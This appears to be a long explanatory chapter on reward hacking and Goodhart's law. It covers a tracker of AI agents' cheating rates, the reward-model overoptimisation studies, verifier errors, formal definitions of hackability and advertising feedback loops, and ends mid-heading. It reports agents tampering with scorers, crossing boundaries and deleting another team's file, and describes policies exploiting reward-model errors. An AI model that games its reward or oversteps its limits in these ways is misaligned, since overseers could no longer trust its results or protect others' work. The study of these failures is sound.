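The hacking cases in *AI Finds A Way* date from 2024 or earlier. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents running on current models cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models and calculated each one's rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

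| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

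These are rates of cheating, not of exploiting software bugs. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which doesn't require faulty code.

The models all faced the same 25 scenarios, so the spread from 0.8% to 62.8% mostly reflects how readily each one takes a shortcut. The rates don't measure how likely a hack is to exist, which is what the 2016 claim is about. Even a low rate can make cheating likely over many runs. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, independently each time, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar runs.

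Planting a hack is another way to separate its existence from its use. Amodei and colleagues suggested this in 2016 under the name "trip wires". Designers deliberately leave a plausible vulnerability, monitor it, and stop the agent if the agent exploits it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses planted hacks for measurement and adds them to a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks. Because the hacks are built to be detectable, a program can identify their use without human inspectors or language-model judges, both of which can be unreliable. The benchmark also tests whether warnings in the prompt reduce cheating, including through exploits the warning does not anticipate, which are the hardest for a designer to list in a system with thousands of components.

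## Abstract rewards and learned models of what people want

Even if the code has no bugs, someone has to specify what it should reward. A program can count points or passed tests, but nobody has managed to write rules that separate helpful answers from unhelpful ones, so developers use a reward model's score. Amodei and colleagues worried about adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs that make neural networks badly wrong. They also had a broader worry about abstract rewards, that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

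### How a reward model learns

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The network gives each answer a score r, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives higher probabilities to the choices people made.

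Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

average score − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the trained model's answers, where p is an answer's probability under the trained model and q is its probability under the original one. It is measured in nats. A KL of zero means the two models behave identically.

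The comparisons can cover only a tiny part of what a chatbot might write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Suppose the reward model has learned M = G + 0.01z, where z is an irrelevant feature of the text that stays between −1 and 1 in ordinary answers. The error in those answers is at most 0.01, so the comparisons will hardly ever reveal it. But an answer with z = 1,000 gets 10 undeserved points, which is an example of extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency.

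### A large model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a chatbot is increasingly optimised for a learned reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as G. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

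With d standing for the square root of KL, and the gold score starting at zero, these formulas fitted its rise and later fall:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means more benefit from optimisation, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, returns to zero when d is 5, and is negative after that. In general, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak.

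Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, which is normally a reason for caution. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported and probably fails close to the starting point.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger chatbot started from a higher gold score, so it gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

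#### Which of the four mechanisms

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to all four Goodhart categories. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. They interpret the amount by which α falls short of that slope as regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β, because optimisation moves the chatbot's answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

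These are interpretations of the curves, since no experiment separated the mechanisms. The extremal reading of β is still the most plausible, because Gaussian noise cannot explain the fall and a larger proxy should be more reliable on unfamiliar answers. In the same paper, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that dividing the optimisation into k equal stages, and retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons after each, would raise the gold score by βd log k and leave the α term unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it also fits the extremal reading, because fresh comparisons would make the unfamiliar answers familiar without removing the noise.

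The experiment also doesn't measure the difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want, because the gold model's preferences are the goal by definition.

### Errors with heavy tails

A different kind of error can make the goal decline. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the proxy is again the goal plus an error, M = G + X, but the error may be heavy-tailed. The probability of an error larger than t then shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

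The table compares two kinds of independent noise, each with variance 3, when the goal is normally distributed with variance 1. The heavy-tailed noise follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score M | Expected G, normal noise | Expected G, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

A high score most likely comes from a fairly good answer with a fairly large error when the noise is normal, but from an average answer with one huge error when the noise is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, a score of 100 therefore carries almost no information about the answer's quality.

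#### Why the drift penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an average score as high as you like while keeping its KL as close to zero as you like. For example, suppose the original model's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could answer as before 99% of the time and give an answer with an error above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. Its average score would rise by about 10 or more, while its average quality would hardly change and its KL would be only 0.15 nats. If it instead gave an answer with an error above a million once in every 100,000 answers, its average score would still rise by about 10 or more, and its KL would fall to 0.0003 nats.

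The penalty works much better against normally distributed errors. If the error had a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the goal rise without limit.

The theorem shows that bad policies with little drift exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, but one, from random tokens, was ambiguous. This makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, though OpenAI's reward models may have differed from the open ones.

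Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that the error depends on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the goal has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for middling answers (G between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. The proxy is unbiased and perfectly accurate about the best answers. Yet as the required score rises, almost every answer that reaches it is a middling one with a large error, so the expected goal never exceeds 1. (Its limit is 1, not 0 as the paper states, because better middling answers need a smaller error to reach the required score.) If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every answer, the expected goal would rise without limit.

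#### Regressional or extremal?

The researchers regard their heavy-tailed result as regressional Goodhart, and titled a technical post about it *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the post that introduced the idea, they explain that they assumed independent error to study the regressional case. They consider extremal Goodhart more important overall.

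When the noise is heavy-tailed, the first of the four diagnostic questions has no clear answer, because noise explains the whole shortfall but G does not keep rising with M. "Regressional" is the better label for the cause, because M = G + X holds for every answer with the same independent noise X. The effect resembles extremal Goodhart, because the proxy is useful at ordinary scores but useless at extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant avoid this ambiguity only because their model of regressional Goodhart assumes normally distributed noise.

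*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares the difference between the two categories to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to overcome, because one can "just use Bayes". But Bayes' rule gives the right-hand column of the table only if the designer knows the shape of the tail. Ordinary scores contain little information about the tail, so the designer still has to extrapolate.

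How far the goal falls can help separate the cases. When the error is independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given threshold, so selecting answers above the threshold cannot lower the average goal. If the average does fall, the error must depend on the answer and cannot be noise alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw a similar line between a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, and a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one applies.

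### How far to optimise

Even with light tails, the usual KL penalty may help less than developers hope. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given KL, so it worked like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with the Rényi divergence. The order-2 version averages the probability ratio itself before taking the logarithm, so a rare answer that has become vastly more likely is penalized heavily. The policy with errors above 1,000 had a KL of 0.15 nats, but its order-2 Rényi divergence is about 11.5. For the policy with errors above a million, the Rényi divergence rises to about 18.4, while the KL fell. Zhang and colleagues prove that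 limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the reward bounded under the heavy tails they study. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept proxy and gold scores closer together than KL did.

The stricter penalty has a drawback, which a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes for a closely related measure, the chi-squared divergence. Penalizing that divergence stops the new policy from making any outcome exponentially more likely than before, including good ones, so it is probably useful only when the original model is already capable.

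*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail of the score distribution for each prompt, then selects answers much like best-of-n when the tail is light and more conservatively when it is heavy. Scores in this setting have a maximum, and a "heavy" tail means that many answers score near it, so the results do not directly test the theorem about unbounded errors.

The right amount of optimisation also depends on how many comparisons the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. Their theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, predicts that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

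√min(log C, KL)

where C is the number of comparisons. More drift helps only until KL reaches roughly log C, and beyond that a developer risks over-optimising. More data helps very slowly. To double the limit that the data sets, a developer would have to raise C to its fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion.

The predicted curve fitted the peak gold scores closely, explaining 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well, but the square root did significantly better for the two larger ones. The fit was only slightly looser when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences.

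Direct alignment methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the goal and found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

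### Adversarial examples without an adversary

An ordinary search can find an "adversarial example" without any attacker. Kwa and colleagues ran a program that repeatedly changed tokens in a sequence to raise its score from a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha. The program had no goal beyond the one its users set, so an example found this way is not adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

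If such a sequence scores highly without being good, the failure is extremal. The chatbot Llama 2 would write the best sequence found in that search with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸², so the reward model had never had to judge anything like it. But it was a weak exploit, since using it in 1% of answers would have caused 13.35 nats of drift and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so much better exploits may exist.

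The same text can cause an extremal or an adversarial Goodhart failure, depending on where it came from. Suppose a company uses a reward model to rank job applications, and the model gives the top score to a certain string of nonsense. If the company's own optimiser finds the string while generating sample applications, the failure is extremal. If an applicant who wants the job pastes it into a CV, the failure is adversarial, with extremal Goodhart as the method. Training the reward model to give the string a low score would help in both cases. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested such adversarial training in 2016, but noted that resistance to counterexamples addresses only some reward hacking.

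### Flaws in ordinary-looking answers

Reward models also make mistakes on fluent, ordinary text. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. In the legal and compliance pairs, the flawed answer matches the sound one in length and structure but has a single defect, such as an unsupported authority or a missing caveat. Eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Size alone did not solve the problem, since a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion.

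Some of the failures were much worse than guessing. One model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer was missing its caveats. Random noise can't explain this, and the answers are not extreme. Liu and colleagues also found that these errors have a consistent pattern inside the networks. They removed the corresponding directions from the final scoring step, without retraining, and this raised the rate of correct preferences on the targeted flaws by 21 percentage points.

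The reward model plausibly learned to reward confidence because people who know a subject well tend to write both better and more confident answers. A chatbot can then raise its score by deleting caveats, even if its answers are no better informed. This would be causal Goodhart, because among answers not altered to raise their scores, the confident ones would be better. Liu and colleagues did not test where the preference came from, so this classification is provisional.

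### Automated verifiers

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. This removes the need to learn an abstract concept, but the verifier is still a proxy. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer ignores the steps that led to it, so a correct guess can receive the same reward as a proof. Code can also pass every test and fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

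*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 50% of a model's answers at first, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 50% to 60%, but the share of answers that are correct has fallen from 45% to 42%.

Moya and colleagues identify two causes of growth in the wrong share. First, accepted wrong answers contribute to each training update in proportion to how common they are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may raise the likelihood of accepted wrong answers even more. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and reverse the growth.

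The sampling test helps to classify this failure. If we generate many answers to one question from an unchanged model and keep those that the verifier accepts, the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same however many we generate. That share is ordinary measurement error. Any increase in it comes from training, which raises the acceptance rate in ways other than making answers correct, so the increase is a causal Goodhart failure.

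Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. A monitor that relies on this record alone therefore cannot detect the wrong answers, and no training correction based on it can be guaranteed to reduce them without also losing correct ones. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they are actually correct, and using the results to adjust training. In their experiment with a language model, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the trend.

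## Goodhart's law as one source among six, and the bleach example

A designer who cannot write rules for the goal or train a network to recognise it can still reward something measurable that usually accompanies success. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists the danger of doing this as "Goodhart's law". That term is older and broader than the paper's use of it, so this source is the hardest of the six to keep separate from the others.

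### From monetary policy to a general adage

Around 1970, Charles Goodhart and other economists at the Bank of England estimated how much money the public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. The Bank used that stability as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending in 1971, because it expected to control the growth of money through interest rates alone. Within a couple of years, the relationship for broad money, which includes deposits that pay interest, had broken down.

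Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the reform itself. Banks could now compete for large deposits, and they offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it. Broad money grew much faster than incomes could explain. The same thing happened in other countries, and the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money. In a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart turned this observation into a half-joking law, which says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

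The British case is closest to causal Goodhart under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, because the reform changed how money and incomes were related. Adversarial Goodhart fits less well because the banks, though they had goals of their own, were competing for customers and not exploiting a target.

The popular wording came two decades later, from writers on accountability. Keith Hoskin wrote in 1996 that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *'Improving ratings'*, a comment on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Strathern (1997) cited Hoskin and gave the law the form now usually quoted: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less it distinguishes between them.

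"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits Goodhart's law to economics and states that once people use a metric as a target, "it ceases to be a good metric". This wording, however, is nearly Strathern's.

All these versions of Goodhart's law describe what happens to the measure, and they can hold without any harm to the goal. If every student works harder and gets a 2.1, the degree class has become a poor measure even though students have learned more. Calling something reward hacking is a stronger claim, because the behaviour must defeat the designer's purpose.

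### Bleach on the floor and bleach down the drain

The Goodhart's law item in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is narrower than the adage, because it covers only cases where a designer chose an objective that appeared to correlate with the task. In the paper's example, the designer notices that a robot's success at cleaning an office is usually proportional to the rate at which it uses supplies such as bleach. If the designer rewards bleach use, the robot may use more bleach than it needs or pour it down the drain.

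Suppose each mess takes 0.1 litres of bleach and 5 to 15 messes appear on an ordinary day. Cleaners then use 0.5 to 1.5 litres a day and always clean ten messes per litre. The goal G is the number of messes cleaned, and the proxy M is the number of litres used. One day, the robot has ten messes to clean and 5 litres of bleach in the cupboard.

| Behaviour | Litres used (M) | Messes cleaned, predicted from M | Messes cleaned (G) |
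|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans with the usual amount | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleans with three times the usual amount | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Pours 1.5 litres away and cleans nothing | 1.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Pours all 5 litres away and cleans nothing | 5 | 50 | 0 |

Tripling the bleach looks like extremal Goodhart. The designer has never seen a day with more than 1.5 litres, and the old proportion no longer holds above that amount because the robot runs out of messes. The sampling test supports this classification. If the designer collected the routines of a thousand human cleaners and kept the one that used the most bleach, that routine would probably be wasteful, even though nobody had used bleach to raise a score.

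Pouring bleach away is causal Goodhart. On ordinary days the cleaning determines how much bleach disappears, but a robot that pours it down the drain sets M directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Extreme values can't explain this failure, since 1.5 litres is an ordinary amount. The ordinary days on which cleaners used 1.5 litres are the days on which they cleaned the most.

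The case for calling the failure causal is stronger than the case for calling it extremal. A robot that uses 1.4 litres on ten messes also wastes bleach, but its total is within the ordinary range. One could still call this extremal, because 0.14 litres per mess is outside the range the designer has seen. One could equally call it causal, because the robot added bleach to raise its score, and the same is true of the robot that uses 3 litres.

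The two failures need different repairs. Capping the reward at 1.5 litres removes any reason to triple the dose, but a robot can still earn the maximum by pouring bleach down the drain without cleaning anything. A meter that counts only bleach leaving the mop would stop the robot from using the drain, but not from tripling the dose. The source called "Goodhart's law" therefore covers more than one kind of Goodhart failure.

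### A class on a list of its own members

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists feedback loops and Goodhart's law as separate sources of reward hacking, but it also calls feedback loops "a special case of Goodhart's law". An example of such a loop is an advertisement that grows more prominent as it becomes more popular.

Most of the other sources fit Goodhart's law too, since visible messes, reward-model scores and points in Q\*bert were all good guides until a system optimised them. A list of the causes of road accidents that read "ice, fog, worn tyres, loss of control" would have a similar overlap, because nearly all accidents involve loss of control. If someone sorted reward hacks by source, the number filed under Goodhart's law would depend mostly on how often they chose a more specific label instead.

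One defence is that Amodei and colleagues meant the Goodhart item only for badly chosen correlates. The text supports this, since it begins with a designer who "chooses" an objective for its apparent correlation with the task. A designer whose robot has only a camera must base the reward on what the camera shows, and one who wants helpful answers must use an imperfect stand-in for helpfulness. A designer who rewards bleach use isn't forced to do so, but trusts its correlation with cleaning.

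The defence works for most of the list, but it doesn't separate feedback loops from Goodhart's law. The designer of an advertising system also chooses clicks because they usually go along with usefulness, so feedback loops are a special case of Goodhart's law even when that item is read narrowly. Whether a choice is forced or free is also a matter of degree. A designer who counts visible messes is still choosing a correlate, though with few alternatives.

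The narrow reading of the Goodhart's law item is still better, because it gives the item some content that the other five sources lack. On this reading, the item is about a designer who trusted a proxy because it correlated with the goal under ordinary conditions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" never claims that the six sources are mutually exclusive, so their overlap is a problem only for someone who wants to use the list as a classification. Later researchers tried to define the underlying idea precisely, and each of the three definitions below captures a different part of it.

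### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can mislead at all. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot makes a definite choice about each room. This proxy sometimes gives two plans the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse plan higher.

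This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare these two policies:

- Clean only the attic. The proxy value is 1 and the true value is 1.
- Clean the kitchen, and also clean the attic with probability one half. The proxy value is 0.5 and the true value is 1.5.

The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if a robot can use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

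The argument is simplest when the robot can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. If two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose the robot follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily under each reward. Any other policy must match the mixture's value at some λ = α under one reward and at some λ = β under the other. If α and β differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

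The result holds even if we consider only policies that come close to the highest proxy score, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Bleach use is hackable by this definition, but so is almost any proxy that a designer might consider. The definition doesn't require the proxy ever to have been a good guide, so the reversed reward M = −G is hackable too. Nor does it depend on whether training would find the misleading policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and give the example of a dishwashing agent that might solve climate change. That behaviour would get a low proxy reward and a high true one, which makes the pair hackable, but nobody need worry that the agent will stumble on it while learning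 to wash dishes.

### A rise followed by a fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use "Goodharting" for cases in which the true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. To measure the fall, they rescale the true reward to run from 0 to 1 and subtract its final value from its peak.

They tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, branching trees and environments with random transitions. In each one they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy at a range of strengths. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The proxies were random mixtures, not measures chosen for a practical task, so this figure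 doesn't estimate how often a real designer's proxy will fail.

The paper's explanation for the fall is geometric, and the bleach example can illustrate it. Suppose the robot starts by dividing its shift equally between idling, cleaning and trickling bleach down the drain. A full shift of cleaning would use 1 litre of bleach, and a full shift of trickling would use 1.5. The robot always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises M fastest.

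| Stage | Idling | Cleaning | Trickling | Litres used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Idle time runs out | 0% | 40% | 60% | 1.3 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.5 |

At first the robot can do more of both activities by idling less, so cleaning rises along with bleach use. Once no idle time is left, the robot can use more bleach only by cleaning less. Its remaining options have changed, but the relationship between each activity and its reward has not, and bleach use is still within the ordinary range. Karwowski and colleagues show that optimisation repeatedly runs into limits like this one, and that each time it changes direction, the true reward may start to fall.

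They propose stopping training early. They first remove differences between the two reward functions that don't affect how policies are ranked, then treat the functions as arrows and measure the angle between them. At 0 degrees, the functions rank all policies the same way. If the designer knows an upper limit on the angle, a formula gives the point where further gains in the proxy are too small for the distance moved, and training stops there. In the bleach example, the angle is about 79 degrees. With that angle as the limit, the rule stops the robot exactly when its idle time runs out.

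Early stopping prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. For example, the robot that stops at 40% cleaning loses the reward it could have earned by cleaning for the whole shift. The rule also needs a reliable limit on the angle. If the true angle exceeds that limit, the fall can be as bad as it would be without the rule.

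This definition leaves out any failure in which G doesn't fall. If the robot cleans all ten messes but triples its use of bleach, G stays at 10, so this doesn't count as Goodharting. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise doesn't count either, because G keeps rising. The definition also correctly excludes the reversed reward.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) comes closest to the narrow item on the 2016 list. It starts from a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

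In the traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, since faster traffic ordinarily means shorter commutes. The cars optimised for average speed block the on-ramps. This keeps highway traffic moving freely and raises the average speed, but the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, most of them already known as examples of reward hacking. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, though the scales differ between rows. They propose two forms of a penalty for drifting from the base policy, and the final column uses the better one.

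| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the goal under the base policy, and optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy. This is good evidence that the definition covers cases people already recognise, though it can't show how common such cases are.

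Under this definition, if the base policy cleans ten messes a day, a robot that pours its bleach away is hacking, but one that triples the dose and still cleans ten is not. To count the waste as hacking, the designer would have to include the cost of bleach in G. Whether a robot is hacking also depends on the base policy. If the base robot cleans only one mess a day, a robot that cleans two and pours the rest of its bleach away counts as an improvement. The definition also accepts any proxy with a positive r, including proxies that no careful designer would trust.

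#### How much protection the penalty gives

The usual penalty for chatbots compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches particular situations, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time saved money but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in individual actions there gave no improvement over the base policy.

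Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ². To calculate it, take the probability of each situation and action under the new policy, divide by its probability under the base policy, average this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtract 1. They prove that

gain in G ≥ (1/r) × (gain in M − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of its standard deviations.

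Suppose someone uses 0.5 litres of bleach to clean 5 messes on half of ordinary days, and 1.5 litres to clean 15 on the other half. On one day in a thousand, they pour 5 litres away and clean nothing. The correlation between bleach used and messes cleaned is about 0.95. A robot that pours 5 litres away every day gains 7.75 standard deviations of M, but χ² is 999 and the square-root term is 9.67. The formula therefore allows G to fall by up to about 2.0 standard deviations, or ten messes, which is almost exactly what happens. With the penalty, the robot scores lower than if it had cleaned as usual, so it has no reason to pour bleach away.

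If nobody has ever poured bleach away, the correlation r in the ordinary record is perfect, and the recommended penalty weight, which is proportional to √(1 − r²), is zero. A designer who calculated the weight from that record would apply no penalty, and the robot would pour all the bleach in the cupboard down the drain. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to policies that take only actions the base policy sometimes takes.

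Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights, rather than relying on the formula alone, and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A designer can do this only with some way of measuring the goal. A rough measurement might be enough, because their penalty worked over a wider range of weights than the usual penalty did.

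## Feedback loops and advertisements that grow with their own popularity

A designer who picks a proxy because it has correlated with the goal assumes that using the proxy won't change the correlation. In a feedback loop, each use of the measure changes its next reading. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an algorithm that displays more popular advertisements in larger type. Larger advertisements draw more clicks, which makes them look even more popular. Amodei and colleagues warn that a small, brief burst of popularity could make an advertisement permanently dominant. The designer meant to use clicks to measure how useful each advertisement was, but the clicks come to reflect the size of the type.

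### What the cited research shows

For this example, the 2016 paper cites *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The system estimates the probability that a user will click a given advertisement in a given position. It multiplies this probability by the advertiser's bid and uses the resulting scores to decide which advertisements appear in which positions.

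"Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems" describes three feedback loops in online advertising. The advertisements users see affect whether they return and click again. The results advertisers get affect their later bids. The pages the system displays determine the data from which it learns to predict clicks.

Their data show how misleading raw click counts can be. On a sample of Bing pages, users clicked the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the system rated the top one as likely to attract a click, and 6.2% of the time when it did not. This suggests that a popular top advertisement helps the second one, but the difference reversed when Bottou and colleagues separated the pages by the second advertisement's own rating. In both groups, users clicked the second advertisement less often when the top one was rated as likely to attract a click (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against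 18.1%). The overall figures probably differ from these because people looking for something to buy click more on everything.

To get around such problems, Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent position across 22 million pages, then used the records to predict the effect of other minimums. The predictions closely matched the results of a separate test with a minimum about 18% lower. But the method assumes that users and advertisers do not react to the change, so it leaves out the slower feedback loops. They also worked out how to include advertisers' reactions to very small changes, but said the full programme remained unfinished.

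The study is good evidence that advertising systems contain loops, but it does not document an advertisement that became dominant through larger type. *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), a paper by Google engineers that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also cites, gives a closer match. In its example, which is also hypothetical, one system predicts clicks on news headlines and a separate component sets the size of the type. If that component starts using the predictions, the system could "gradually and endlessly increase the size of all headlines", according to the passage quoted in *Machine Learning* (2016), a blog summary of the paper.

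### Two advertisements and a multiplier

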